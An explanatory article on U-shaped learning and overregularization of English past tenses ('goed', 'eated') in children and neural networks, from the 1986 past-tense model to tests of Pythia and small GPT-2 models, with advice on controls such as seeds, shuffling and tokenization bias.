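Adding verbs gradually answers the complaint that the 1986 change was absurdly abrupt, and it is closer to how children learn verbs, a few at a time. But the growth of the training set still drives the errors, so the explanation works for children only if their vocabularies grow in the right way at the right time. The lecture notes *Artificial neural networks, child development and the 'U-shaped curve'* (McConville and Thompson, 2012) put children's rapid vocabulary growth in the second half of the second year. But overregularization starts about a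 year later, when new regular verbs are arriving more slowly than before. Children might need time to absorb the new verbs, so a delayed effect is still possible, but the network's errors began at once.

Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won the debate. They added that language research had meanwhile adopted the central idea behind the network, that learners pick up statistical patterns from what they hear.

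### Keeping the verbs the same

By 2018, engineers had much better networks for turning one string of sounds into another. In an encoder-decoder network, one part processes the verb's sounds in order, and another produces the past tense one sound at a time, drawing on the input at each step. It can distinguish words of any length. The 1986 coding had trouble even with "slit" and "silt", which have the same four sounds but no group of three in common.

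In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell trained a recurrent neural network on a fixed set of English verbs. Of their 4,039 verbs, 168 were irregular. They held back a fifth of the total for development and testing, and trained the network on the rest for 100 passes, with each verb appearing once per pass. It then produced the correct past tense for 99.8 per cent of the training verbs and 98.9 per cent of the regular verbs in the test set. Pinker and Prince had estimated that the 1986 network preferred the correct form for only about 67 per cent of verbs.

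When the training data stayed the same throughout, Kirov and Cotterell found no clear U-shaped curve for irregular verbs as a group. Instead, many individual verbs switched back and forth between correct and incorrect forms. For "fly", the network was producing "flied" on pass 6, "flew" on pass 31 and "flied" again on pass 40. It produced "flay" on pass 42, then went through "flied" and "flew" twice more before settling on "flew" at pass 70. For "cling", it alternated between "clinged" and "clung", and produced the unchanged "cling" once.

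The network's alternation between forms partly matches children's, and a change in the mix of verbs cannot explain it. But the listed sequences for "fly" and "cling" both start with an error, whereas Adam produced hundreds of correct irregular forms before his first error. Kirov and Cotterell also presented common verbs no more often than rare ones, on the grounds that people seem to generalise from the number of different words that follow a pattern. Their design therefore could not test whether the network shares children's strong tendency to get common verbs right.

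Kirov and Cotterell also compared the network with people on invented verbs. The linguists Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes had asked adults for the past tense of words like "rife", for which some said "rifed" and others "rofe". For each form, Kirov and Cotterell compared the share of people who produced it with the probability the network gave it. They measured the match by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the forms in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones. Albright and Hayes's own program, which learns explicit rules, scored 0.35 and 0.36.

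### Different seeds, different answers

Those correlations came from one trained network. In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained 20 networks of the same design, ten on each of two lists of verbs. Within each list, the networks differed only in their random seed. All 20 learned the real verbs almost perfectly, but on the invented verbs their correlations with people ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell's figures were near the top of what this design can produce.

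Perhaps each network should stand for one person, in which case some variation between networks is natural. Corkery and colleagues tested this by training 50 networks and drawing 100 answers per verb from each. The pooled answers correlated with people's at 0.45 on regular forms but only 0.19 on irregular ones, well below the rule-based program. For the invented verb "chind", people most often left the verb unchanged, while the networks most often produced "chound". The pooled networks did reproduce people's broad tendency to give more irregular answers for invented verbs that resemble real irregular ones.

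Corkery and colleagues also tested ten of the networks every ten passes. The networks' correlation with people on invented verbs was highest after only ten passes, at 0.47 for regular forms and 0.50 for irregular ones. At that stage, the networks got just 6.5 per cent of real irregular verbs right, whereas the adults in the experiment knew those verbs. A researcher who picked the checkpoint with the highest correlation would have chosen a network that could hardly produce a correct irregular past tense. Corkery and colleagues describe this as a tension between modelling people on real words and on invented ones.

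### Changing the mix of verbs

In *How do we get there?*, Ma and Gao (2022) varied the training mix directly. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, only on pairs of verb forms, and tested them on 60 regular and 20 irregular real verbs left out of training. The table gives the results for their basic version, averaged over five seeds.

| Training data | Regular share of examples | Accuracy on new regular verbs | Accuracy on new irregular verbs |
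|---|---|---|---|
| Every verb once per pass | 96% | 97.0% | 2.0% |
| Every verb as often as it occurs in English | 69% | 98.0% | 11.0% |
| Only irregular verbs repeated by frequency | 8% | 95.7% | 22.0% |
| 283 regular and 129 irregular verbs per pass | 69% | 77.0% | 21.0% |
| 129 of each per pass | 50% | 72.7% | 23.0% |
| 48 regular and 129 irregular verbs per pass | 27% | 58.7% | 32.0% |

In the third row, regular verbs make up only 8 per cent of the examples, yet the network still adds "-ed" correctly to almost all new regular verbs. It had thousands of different regular verbs to learn from, and repeating the irregular ones did little to weaken the pattern. Pinker and Prince's two ways of counting children's verbs therefore need to be considered separately, because a child can hear mostly irregular verbs and still hear many different verbs with "-ed".

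Across the last three rows, the number of irregular verbs stays constant while the number of regular verbs falls. Accuracy on new regular verbs falls steadily, although part of the fall may come from the smaller total amount of training. Accuracy on irregular verbs rises from 21 to 32 per cent, but 20 verbs and five seeds give only 100 answers, so each percentage point is a single answer. The network was not trained on these irregular verbs, and a person who had never heard "forsook" would probably say "forsaked". The scores measure generalisation at the end of training, so they cannot show whether there was a U-shaped curve during training.

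Many of the errors came from treating an irregular verb as a regular one. In one version, Ma and Gao trained the network to output "regular" or "irregular" before the past tense, then corrected that label themselves during the test. For a network trained on verbs at their natural frequencies, accuracy on new irregular verbs rose from 10 to 54 per cent. So the network could often form the irregular past tense once it had the right label. Ma and Gao take such results as evidence of some abstract distinction between the two classes, which would make it harder to draw a simple contrast between rules and associations.

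The correlation between the models and people on regular forms of invented verbs again varied widely, from −0.19 to 0.70 across all of Ma and Gao's settings. People gave at least some irregular answers for all but one of the 58 verbs, whereas one of the two best-matching versions gave only the regular form for 36 of them. Ma and Gao conclude that their transformers are not good models of how people form past tenses.

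### Controls for a new study

The simplest safeguard is to keep the share of regular verbs constant throughout training, both among the different verbs and among all the examples, along with the frequency of each verb. If accuracy still dips, a shift in the mix cannot be the cause. A researcher who wants the vocabulary to grow as a child's does should take the schedule from recordings of children and settle on it before looking at any learning curve. Researchers can also test the schedule's effect by changing when the new verbs arrive. If the verbs arrive at pass 50 instead of pass 11 and the dip moves with them, the schedule is producing it.

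Published language models need the same check, even though nobody trained them on lists of verbs. Olmo 3's developers, for instance, changed the mix of text twice during pretraining. A drop in accuracy that begins at either change is open to Pinker and Prince's objection.

A run with shuffled order uses the same examples as the original but mixes early and late ones. The 1986 study would have been ideal for this test because its first phase contained 100 of the 79,900 presentations, so shuffling would have left the overall content almost untouched. If the dip disappeared, the order of the data would be responsible. Shuffling also protects against unplanned order in a model's data, such as simple texts appearing before difficult ones.

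Several seeds are necessary because networks with nearly identical accuracy can differ widely in how closely they resemble people. Corkery and colleagues found this with ten runs. Researchers should show the individual curves alongside the average, since averaging can hide dips that occur at different times in different runs. Where possible, they should vary the starting values and the order of the examples separately to see which makes the difference.

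When a model's accuracy on irregular verbs dips, invented verbs help to identify the kind of error. The researcher tests them at every checkpoint, together with irregular verbs that the model has already produced correctly. If the model starts adding "-ed" to invented verbs at about the time it starts saying "goed", it is probably extending a general pattern. If it gets worse at producing "went" but treats invented verbs as before, it may simply be forgetting. Some of the invented verbs should sound unlike any common English verb, because a model can handle "spling" by copying "cling". The researcher should also compare the model's answers with the full range of people's answers, since a model that always gives the most popular one would miss the minority who say "splung".

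## Checking whether any learner would show the same curve

Keeping the mix of verbs constant rules out the training schedule as the cause of a dip, and using several seeds makes chance an unlikely cause. The dip might still reveal little about how the learner forms past tenses, because many learners could show one when they learn a rule along with its exceptions. Tasks with one dominant pattern and some systematic exceptions are called quasiregular. English spelling is another example, since "pint" doesn't rhyme with "mint", "hint" and "tint".

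Children show U-shaped curves outside language too. *Double descent in human learning* (Said, 2023) describes research from around 1980 in which children of an intermediate age thought that mixing two glasses of equally sweet water would make the water sweeter. They had learned that amounts add up and wrongly applied this to sweetness. A mechanism specific to verbs could not explain that error.

### A learner with two weights

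A learner with only two adjustable numbers, *w* and *v*, can produce a dip. It is an illustration, not a model of a child or of any real network. For every regular verb, the output is *w* and the correct answer is +1, meaning "add -ed". For "go", the only exception, the output is *w* + *v* and the correct answer is −1, meaning "went". An output above zero for "go" means "goed".

Let *p*ᵣ be the share of regular verbs in the training examples and *p*ₑ the share of "go". Training reduces half the average squared error, ½[*p*ᵣ(*w* − 1)² + *p*ₑ(*w* + *v* + 1)²], by moving each weight down the slope of that error:

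- d*w*/d*t* = *p*ᵣ(1 − *w*) − *p*ₑ(1 + *w* + *v*)
- d*v*/d*t* = −*p*ₑ(1 + *w* + *v*)

Suppose the learner starts with both weights at zero and first trains only on "go". The two equations are then identical, so the weights fall together until each reaches −0.5. The output for "go" is now −1, which is correct, but half of it comes from *w*, the weight that also controls every regular verb.

Now 90 per cent of the examples become regular, a cruder version of the change in the 1986 schedule. From then on, the output for "go" at time *t* is

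−1 + 1.464(e^(−0.089*t*) − e^(−1.011*t*))

| Time since the switch | *w* (output for regular verbs) | *v* | *w* + *v* (output for "go") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.35 | −0.55 | −0.19 |
| 2.6 | 0.76 | −0.71 | +0.06 |
| 10 | 0.93 | −1.32 | −0.40 |
| 30 | 0.99 | −1.89 | −0.90 |

(Each entry is rounded separately.) The regular verbs raise *w* quickly, at a rate of about 1.011. Only "go" can change *v*, and it makes up one example in ten, so the correction is much slower, at a rate of 0.089. The learner says "goed" from about time 1.7 to time 4.0, then returns to "went".

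If "go" makes up only 1 per cent of the examples after the switch, its output peaks at +0.42 and stays above zero until about time 41. So rarer exceptions go further wrong and take longer to recover, even though the learner has no memory store that could fail to retrieve a rare word.

If the learner instead starts from zero and sees the 90:10 mix throughout, its output for "go" climbs to +0.44 at time 1.8 and doesn't fall below zero until about time 6.9, so it goes from wrong to right without an early period of producing "went".

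If the weights start at zero, no other constant mix would produce a U-shaped curve. For any mix, the output for "go" is −1 plus two terms that each shrink exponentially at their own rate. The slope can be zero at most once, so the curve can change direction at most once. To go from right to wrong and back to right, the output would have to start at zero, fall, rise and fall again, which takes two changes of direction.

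This proof covers only the two-weight learner. A learner with more weights has more exponential terms, so its output can change direction more often. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which the error of linear models falls, rises and falls again during training, because some training labels are incorrect and the models learn some features faster than others.

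### Dips when the data stay the same

Adding a layer to a network can make its answers get worse and then better, even when the data don't change. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The network has a hidden layer, and every unit just adds up its inputs. It learns the strongest distinctions in the data first. A distinction twice as strong takes about half as long to learn, because the learning time is roughly (*τ*/*s*) ln(*s*/*ε*), where *s* is the strength of the distinction in the data, *ε* is its small starting value in the network, and *τ* depends on the learning rate.

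Animals differ from plants more than birds differ from fish, so the network learns to tell animals from plants first. One of the two animals it learns about can fly, and for a while the network predicts to some extent that the other, a salmon, can fly too. It drops this error when it learns to tell birds from fish. Saxe and colleagues connect this with false beliefs that children hold without being taught them, such as that worms have bones.

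They also prove that a network without the hidden layer never makes this kind of error if the inputs for different items do not overlap. In the two-weight example the inputs do overlap, because all verbs share *w*, so the output for "go" can move in the wrong direction even without a hidden layer.

The salmon's curve does go from right to wrong and back to right, but the network was right at first only because it had learned nothing and predicted no properties for anything. The network's dip is therefore much weaker evidence of overregularization than the dip of a child who had already learned to say "went".

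The same question arises about Sabatelli's wavy-line experiment, in which the mix of examples never changes. The regular pattern is the curve sin(2π*x*) for *x* between 0 and 1, and the exception is a stretch from 0.55 to 0.70 where the curve sits 0.8 higher. A network with two hidden layers of 128 units learned the curve from 256 points, about 15 per cent of them on the raised stretch. Sabatelli repeated the training with 20 seeds and measured the offset, which is how far the network's output on the raised stretch lay above the regular curve. The offset is 0 if the network follows the regular pattern there and 0.8 if it gets the exception right.

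The average offset fell from about 0.65 to 0.43, then climbed towards 0.8. The network's error on the regular part kept falling while its performance on the exceptions got worse. When the offset was lowest, the output was about halfway between the two patterns. The dip was deeper when exceptions were rarer. With 2.5 per cent exceptions, or about six points, the offset fell by about 0.5, almost back to the regular curve, but with 40 per cent it hardly fell.

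Sabatelli then tried three other regular curves with the same raised stretch. On one, the offset fell from 0.768 to 0.412, and another also produced a clear dip. On the third, the fall was only 0.005. Sabatelli leaves open why the results differed.

The formulas suggest a possible answer. On the middle part of the raised stretch, where Sabatelli measured the offset, the original curve averages −0.70, so the correct value for the exception averages 0.10. A network that has learned almost nothing and outputs roughly zero everywhere is already nearly right there, as it is on the two other curves that produced a dip. On the curve that produced no dip, the correct value averages about 1.28, so an output of zero is far off.

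The early success could therefore be partly an accident of where the exception lies. Sabatelli interprets it as learning, because the error on the exception first falls by a factor of 1.5 to 2, but learning only the overall average of the data could also reduce that error. Lowering the stretch by 0.8 instead of raising it would help to distinguish these explanations, because zero would then be a bad guess. If the network still approached the exception, moved away from it and then recovered, the early success would be real learning.

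A language model can also produce the correct form before it has learned anything about the past tense. If "went" is common in its training text and "goed" is almost absent, the model may give "went" a higher probability than "goed" in every context. Researchers can check for this by comparing the probabilities of "went" and "go" after "Yesterday she" and after "Tomorrow she will".

### People and networks on the same task

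Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, gave 207 people a small quasiregular problem. Participants sorted pictures of eight bugs into "good" and "bad" over 240 trials, with feedback on each. A single feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two. For each participant, the researchers trained a network with 32 hidden units on the same sequence of bugs.

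When a quarter of the trials were exceptions throughout, neither people nor networks began by getting the exceptions right. Both went from wrong to right, like the two-weight learner starting from zero. People's accuracy on the exceptions averaged 44 per cent in the first 48 trials, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, because many were applying the rule to every bug. The networks' accuracy was lowest around trial 70, also at 44 per cent, and stayed below 50 per cent until trial 139.

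Another group saw many exceptions at first and none by the end. In the final test, only 19.4 per cent of this group followed the rule and its exceptions, compared with 44.4 per cent of those who saw the constant mix. For the networks, the figures were 29.2 and 41.3 per cent. In a follow-up, the networks caught up after 48 more trials with the normal mix. The order of the examples affected people and a very small network in similar ways.

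Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random answers to fit people's average accuracy, so the resemblance is less striking than it looks. They also have evidence besides accuracy. Early in training, the networks' hidden units separated the bugs almost entirely by the rule, and the features that identify the exceptions began to matter only later. With the constant mix, people at first took no longer over exceptions than over other bugs, but by the fourth block of trials they took about 11 per cent longer. Both results fit a learner that starts with the rule and later attends to other features. Agreement on a second kind of measure is better evidence of a similar process than another matching accuracy curve.

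### When a learner has to abandon the right answer

In some settings, no learner can avoid a U-shaped curve. *On the Necessity of U-Shaped Learning*, by Carlucci and Case, uses a mathematical model of language learning that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967. In this model, a language is a set of sentences, and the learner receives all of them one by one, in any order and possibly with repetitions, but no examples of incorrect sentences. After each sentence, the learner proposes a grammar for the whole language. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its grammars are correct. The curve is U-shaped if the learner proposes a correct grammar, then an incorrect one, and later a correct one again.

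Whether such curves are necessary depends on what counts as success. If the learner must settle on a single grammar, it never needs a U-shaped curve, because any collection of languages that can be learned this way can also be learned without ever abandoning a correct grammar. If the learner may keep alternating between a few different grammars for the same language, it can learn additional collections of languages, and learning those requires U-shaped curves.

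To prove this, suppose a learner uses this freedom but never abandons a correct grammar. A second learner watches it and copies each new grammar the first time it appears, ignoring repetitions. Once the first learner finds a correct grammar, every grammar it proposes afterward is also correct, and only finitely many of them are new. The second learner therefore settles on a single correct grammar. So without U-shaped curves, a learner that may alternate between grammars can master only what a learner with a single final grammar can.

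Another proof uses a finite list and a general rule. Suppose a learner sees the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and guesses "all even numbers". If it keeps seeing only those numbers, it must eventually switch to "just 2, 4 and 6", because that is also one of the languages it must be able to learn. When 8 and 10 appear, it has to return to "all even numbers". A cautious learner could avoid returning to an abandoned guess here by starting with the short list. Carlucci and Case describe more complicated collections of languages where no order of guesses avoids it.

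Nobody has shown that English verbs are such a collection. If they were, every successful learner would have to be capable of a U-shaped curve, and finding one in both children and models would not be evidence of a shared mechanism. In many of the proofs, the languages contain coded descriptions of their own grammars, and Carlucci and Case say that finding natural examples is still a challenge. In the even-number example, the learner starts with the rule and then switches to the list, which is the reverse of the child's order. Gold's model also counts a grammar as correct only if it gets the entire language right, whereas a two-year-old who says "went" has only one verb right.

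### Double descent

Machine learning has another error curve that improves, worsens and improves again, called double descent. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) trained large image-recognition networks on photographs, some of which they had deliberately mislabelled. The error on new photographs fell, rose at about the point where the network could fit nearly all its training examples, and fell again. When Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, removed the wrong labels from an example of this kind, the double descent disappeared. Unbalanced data may also contribute. The networks in *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025) showed double descent when some classes were much more common than others, but not when all were equally common. However, the unbalanced data set was also much larger.

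Said sees a partial analogy with "goed", but notes that children get worse on particular items rather than in general. *Forget Me Not* (2025) adds that the items a network gains during its recovery are often not the ones it lost. A double-descent curve can therefore match the shape of the children's curve even if no verb goes from right to wrong and back. Error can also rise and fall as models get larger. Moisescu-Pareja and Dohmatob (2026), in *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data*, prove that mixing data sources with very different scales can produce several such peaks, even with correct labels and a linear model. But *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that double descent generally does not appear across language models of increasing size, so it is not an obvious explanation for a dip on irregular verbs.

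### How much a bare dip is worth

A dip is evidence of a shared mechanism only if it is more likely when the mechanism is shared than when it isn't. Dips are not inevitable: Kirov and Cotterell found no clear dip for irregular verbs as a group, and one of Sabatelli's curves produced almost none. But learners with no words or grammar can also produce dips. A dip on its own, even with constant data and many seeds, is therefore only slight evidence that a model forms past tenses as children do.

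The lack of a dip is also weak evidence against a shared mechanism. The two-weight learner follows the same equations whether it starts with "go" alone or with the full mix, but its curve is U-shaped only when it starts with "go" alone. A child and a model could share a mechanism and still have different curves because the verbs were presented to them in a different order.

Some of the finer details of children's errors also appear in simple learners. Children overregularize rare verbs more than common ones. In the two-weight example, errors are likewise larger on rarer exceptions, and Sabatelli's network showed a similar effect when exceptions as a whole were rarer. But nothing in these simple learners explains why children get "forget" right, or why they overregularize verbs like "know" more than those ending in "t" or "d".

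A researcher can measure how much of a match any learner would show by training a much simpler network on the same verbs, with the same frequencies and in the same order. If the simple network's accuracy also dips, or is also lower on rare verbs, those features are not evidence for a mechanism that only the child and the language model share. If the language model makes errors on the same verbs as children and the simple network does not, the match is harder to explain without such a mechanism.

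## Testing language models for overregularization during training

To test a language model for overregularization, a researcher compares the probabilities it assigns to forms like "ate" and "eated" at each checkpoint. The controls for past-tense networks still apply, but with language models, the way text is divided into tokens can also change the shape of the learning curve, even if the model's grammar stays the same.

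### Models with a saved history

The researcher needs a model with published training text, many early checkpoints and, ideally, several seeds. Three families come closest.

| Models | Parameters | Training text | Saved copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | 300 billion tokens | 154 per run: at the start, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every 1,000 steps to 143,000 |
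| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens | For the smaller model, none between the start and step 1,000, by which point it has read about 4 billion tokens |
| BabyLM-100M | About 124 million | 100 million words, read up to ten times | Every million words to 10 million, every 10 million to 100 million, then every 100 million to a billion |

Pythia suits the purpose best because it also has the most seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten per size. Each new seed changes both the model's starting weights and the order of the training text, so these runs can't separate their effects.

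Models change fastest at the beginning of training, so checkpoints should be close together there and further apart later. Pythia's early checkpoints follow this pattern, with each one saved after twice as many steps as the last. But each step uses about 2.1 million tokens, so Pythia passes 100 million tokens between steps 32 and 64, after fewer than 50 parameter updates. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) cites an estimate for BabyLM that an English-speaking child hears roughly 100 million words by age 12.

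Counting words is therefore a poor way to match a Pythia checkpoint to a child's age, and milestones work better. Children start to overregularize at about the time they reliably mark the past tense of regular verbs, so a researcher can find the training step at which the model marks it reliably and look for errors from there.

The spacing also leaves gaps. Pythia trains on another billion tokens between steps 512 and 1,000 with no copy saved, so the saved copies would not show a dip that began and ended in that interval. Researchers who can train a small model themselves can narrow such gaps by saving more copies in the period of interest.

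Among the 50 runs, van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers, both with 410 million parameters and sudden spikes in training error. Ordinary runs also differ from one another. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and settled near 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If agreement is similar for verbs, different runs will get only some of the same verbs wrong, so a comparison with children's errors needs many runs.

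The smaller models also lost accuracy on such questions between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A late dip on irregular verbs may be part of a general decline. Researchers can check this by testing regular verbs at the same checkpoints.

### Choosing the verbs

The test at each checkpoint should include only verbs whose plain and past forms have both appeared in the training text by then, because a model can't unlearn "ate" before it has seen the word. The PolyPythias release includes the text in the order each seed's training run used it, so a researcher can count how often "ate" had appeared by any step.

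A model may have seen "ate" in training without having learned it, so a switch to "eated" should count as a dip only if the same run preferred "ate" at several consecutive checkpoints beforehand. Each verb and each seed needs its own curve before any averaging.

### Scoring one pair

Suppose a model has read "Yesterday I" and its vocabulary contains "ate" as a single token, while "eated" takes two, "eat" and "ed". The probabilities below are invented. Surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of each probability.

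| | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| "ate" | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| "eat" | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| "ed" after "eat" | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| "eated" (both tokens) | 0.00002 | 10.82 |

The probability of "eated" is the product of the probabilities of its two parts, so the model gives "ate" 50 times the probability of "eated". A minimal-pair test counts this as correct.

Unlike minimal-pair accuracy, children's error rates measure how often the wrong form appears. The equivalent for this model is 0.00002 ÷ (0.00002 + 0.001), or 2 per cent, close to the children's median of 2.5 per cent. So a model could for a time make errors as often as a typical child while its minimal-pair accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. Accuracy falls only when the model assigns a higher probability to "eated" than to "ate", and most children never favour the wrong form for most verbs. A study should report the error share as well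 as the accuracy.

Plotting the two forms separately also helps. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026) make this point about sentences like "Tom laughed me" in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*. The gap between a correct sentence and an incorrect one can change because only the correct one became more or less likely. In the past-tense test, a dip counts as overregularization only if "eated" becomes more probable, not merely if "ate" becomes less probable.

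*minicons* (2022) describes a free library that computes such probabilities, so researchers don't have to write the scoring software themselves. One of its examples tracks a model's choices between minimal pairs through training.

### How tokens distort the score

Longer strings usually have lower probabilities because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one. Dividing the surprisal by the number of tokens is one way to correct for length. In the example, "eated" then scores 5.41 per token and "ate" still scores 6.91, so "eated" now appears to be the more likely form. The result therefore depends on whether the surprisal is divided by token count, a choice that has nothing to do with grammar.

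Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, measured how much more probable a model makes a word when the word has its own token. Common methods of building a vocabulary rank candidate tokens and keep those above a cutoff that developers set in advance. Words just above and just below the cutoff should be similar in other respects, so a jump in probability at the cutoff can be attributed to having a token. A word with its own token was about 17 times more probable than it would have been if split into two tokens in a model with 57 million parameters, and about 2.7 times more probable in a model with 850 million.

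If the token for "ate" accounted for a factor of 17 in the model's preference, the real preference in the example would be only about three to one, and the error share would be 25 per cent instead of 2. This estimate is rough because the factor is an average for words near the cutoff, and "ate" is far more common than those words.

The bias also changes during training. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a one-token "ate" is therefore about 32,000 times as probable as a two-token "eated", and the model scores 100 per cent on such pairs before any training. Lesci and colleagues found that the bias started high, dropped sharply by step 2,000 and then slowly grew. An advantage for "ate" that shrinks and grows back could produce a U-shaped curve by itself. They didn't test past tenses, so nobody knows how often this happens,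 but it is a serious rival explanation for any dip in the first few thousand steps.

One control is to score a second wrong form with the same structure, such as "eatly". If "eated" becomes more probable while "eatly" does not, the model is extending "-ed" specifically rather than just getting better at continuing a word after "eat". Another control is to use verbs whose correct and incorrect forms have the same number of tokens.

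*How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) found that differences in token length biased the usual comparison of sentence probabilities. These differences hardly affected another method, which asks the model whether a sentence is acceptable and compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Early checkpoints can rarely understand such a question, so the method helps mainly with finished models.

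Word frequency is harder to control. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) stresses that the two sentences in a minimal pair should be balanced for length and word frequency. "Ate" and "eated" can't be balanced for frequency because "ate" is far more common than "eated", which hardly ever appears in print. A model's early success may reflect only that difference, so the comparison of past and future contexts is needed here too.

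### When the ending is invisible

Tokenization affects what the model can learn as well as how it scores. A child hears the same ending in "walked", "played" and "called". If each word is a single token, the model receives three unrelated symbols and has to learn from their contexts that they have anything in common.

*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in Pythia for the verb ending "-s", as in "he walks". Pythia has a token for "s", but rarely produces it after common verbs, because their "-s" forms have their own tokens. The model must therefore memorise the link between the forms with and without "-s" for hundreds of verbs, much as English speakers memorise "is" and "are".

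For such a model, the past tenses of many regular verbs are as arbitrary in form as "went". It can still learn "-ed" as an ending from rarer verbs, which the tokenizer (the program that divides the text) splits into pieces, but it has less basis than a child for attaching "-ed" to "go". If it never favours "goed", the tokenizer could be responsible, so the result would be weak evidence about whether the model and children form past tenses in the same way.

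### A test on speech to children

Haga, Sugawara and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test so far in *Modeling Overregularization in Children with Small Language Models*, training three small models from scratch. Two were versions of GPT-2 with about 11 and 30 million parameters, which predict each token from the text before it. The third, BabyBERTa, has 8.5 million parameters and fills in missing tokens using the text on both sides.

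The main training text was about 5 million words of American English that adults had spoken to children. For comparison, Haga and colleagues also used 500,000 sentences from Wikipedia and a mixture of the two. They ran every combination with five random seeds. Most of their analysis concerns models that process text one character at a time, which gives them access to the "ed" in "walked".

The researchers generated 1,000 sets of three sentences, such as "John wrote this article", "John writed this article" and "John wroted this article". At each step, they scored only verbs whose plain and past forms had already appeared in training. Errors like "goed" made up only 0.49 per cent of the past-tense verbs in the training speech.

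Averaged over all verbs, none of the models developed as children do. Most curves for the character-level GPT-2 models dipped within the first 4,000 steps, but nearly all of them started at about 50 per cent correct or lower, so they had no early period of correct forms. At the end of training, these models still chose almost at random between correct and overregularized forms. BabyBERTa chose the overregularized form more than 80 per cent of the time for most of training.

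Haga and colleagues also tried an ordinary tokenizer and found that it stored many past tenses as single tokens. When they changed the tokenizer to split off the ending, the models chose the correct form more often, but still only about 60 per cent of the time by the end of training.

### One class of verbs

The results change somewhat when the verbs are separated into the eight classes that Bybee and Slobin used for children. One class contains "bring", "have", "buy", "make", "catch" and "teach", which change their vowel and end in a new "t" or "d". For these verbs, the smaller GPT-2 model favoured the correct forms between about steps 1,000 and 2,000, the overregularized forms until about step 4,000, and then gradually the correct forms again. But it had also favoured the errors before step 1,000, and the curve was still fluctuating at the end.

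Haga and colleagues count this as a partial match with the three stages of the textbook account, but the match is weaker than that suggests. Children in Bybee and Slobin's sample got this class of verbs right 90 per cent of the time, so a model that prefers "maked" for a long stretch of training overregularizes far more than they did.

The clearest U-shaped curves within the class came from "have" and "make". Across all classes, "lose", "read", "break", "wake" and "come" also had U-shaped curves. Haga and colleagues note that the past tenses of these verbs are spelled much like their plain forms, as with "make" and "made", and suggest that processing text by character explains the curves. "Read" is an especially doubtful case because its past tense is spelled identically to its present, so a model can prefer "read" to "readed" without having learned any past form.

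Warm-up might also explain the dip. Developers often start training with small adjustments to the parameters and gradually make them larger. In these GPT-2 models, this warm-up period lasted for the first 6,000 of 12,000 steps, which included the early success, the whole dip and the start of the recovery. Training the models again with a shorter warm-up would show whether the dip moves.

Verbs that don't change, like "hurt", stayed mostly correct, as they do in children. Other classes matched children less well. By the end of training, the model preferred overregularized forms for five of the eight classes, and did so 90 per cent of the time for "build", "bend" and "spend". Verbs like "know" and "throw", which are among the hardest for children, were not in those five classes.

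The model may resemble children more in how verb frequency affects it than Haga and colleagues allow. They found no clear link between how common a verb was and how often the model got it right, but for the smaller GPT-2 model trained on speech to children, the correlation was 0.42. The measures differ, but that is about as strong as the link Marcus and colleagues found between how often parents use a form and how rarely their child gets it wrong. For BabyBERTa, the correlation was −0.29, the opposite of the pattern in children.

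### The kinds of errors

The GPT-2 models preferred errors like "eated" to errors like "ated" at every stage, which fits the overall pattern in children. But they never showed the shift towards "ated" that Kuczaj thought tends to occur in older children. BabyBERTa mostly preferred "ated". The version trained on Wikipedia started with "eated" and moved to "ated", but it had no U-shaped curve. So no model had both a child-like curve and a child-like sequence of errors.

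That comparison would be stronger evidence if the models had learned the past tense. Haga and colleagues consider two possible reasons why they didn't. Many of the test sentences contain no word like "yesterday", so a model may favour strings that resemble the very common plain forms. Or the models and their training text may be too small. The past-tense networks of Kirov and Cotterell did far better, but their task was easier because each example paired a plain verb with its past tense. We can't infer much about larger models from the failure of models this small.

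### How common U-shaped curves are

With eight classes of verbs and unstable curves, one class might look U-shaped by chance. Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024), in *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, help judge how likely that is. BLiMP is a widely used collection of English minimal pairs in 67 sets, each testing one point of grammar. Bunzeck and Zarrieß tracked models' performance on all 67 sets during a single pass over the training text, with ten checkpoints in the first tenth of training and nine in the rest. They tested six Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and four models with 3 or 11 million parameters that were trained on BabyLM's collection.

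They sorted the curves by eye, with the help of fitted polynomials:

| Shape of curve | Small models | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Quick rise, then level | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| Slow start, rapid rise, then level | 12.3% | 13.2% |
| No real change | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| U-shaped | 12.3% | 4.0% |
| Erratic, or worse by the end | 27.2% | 22.4% |

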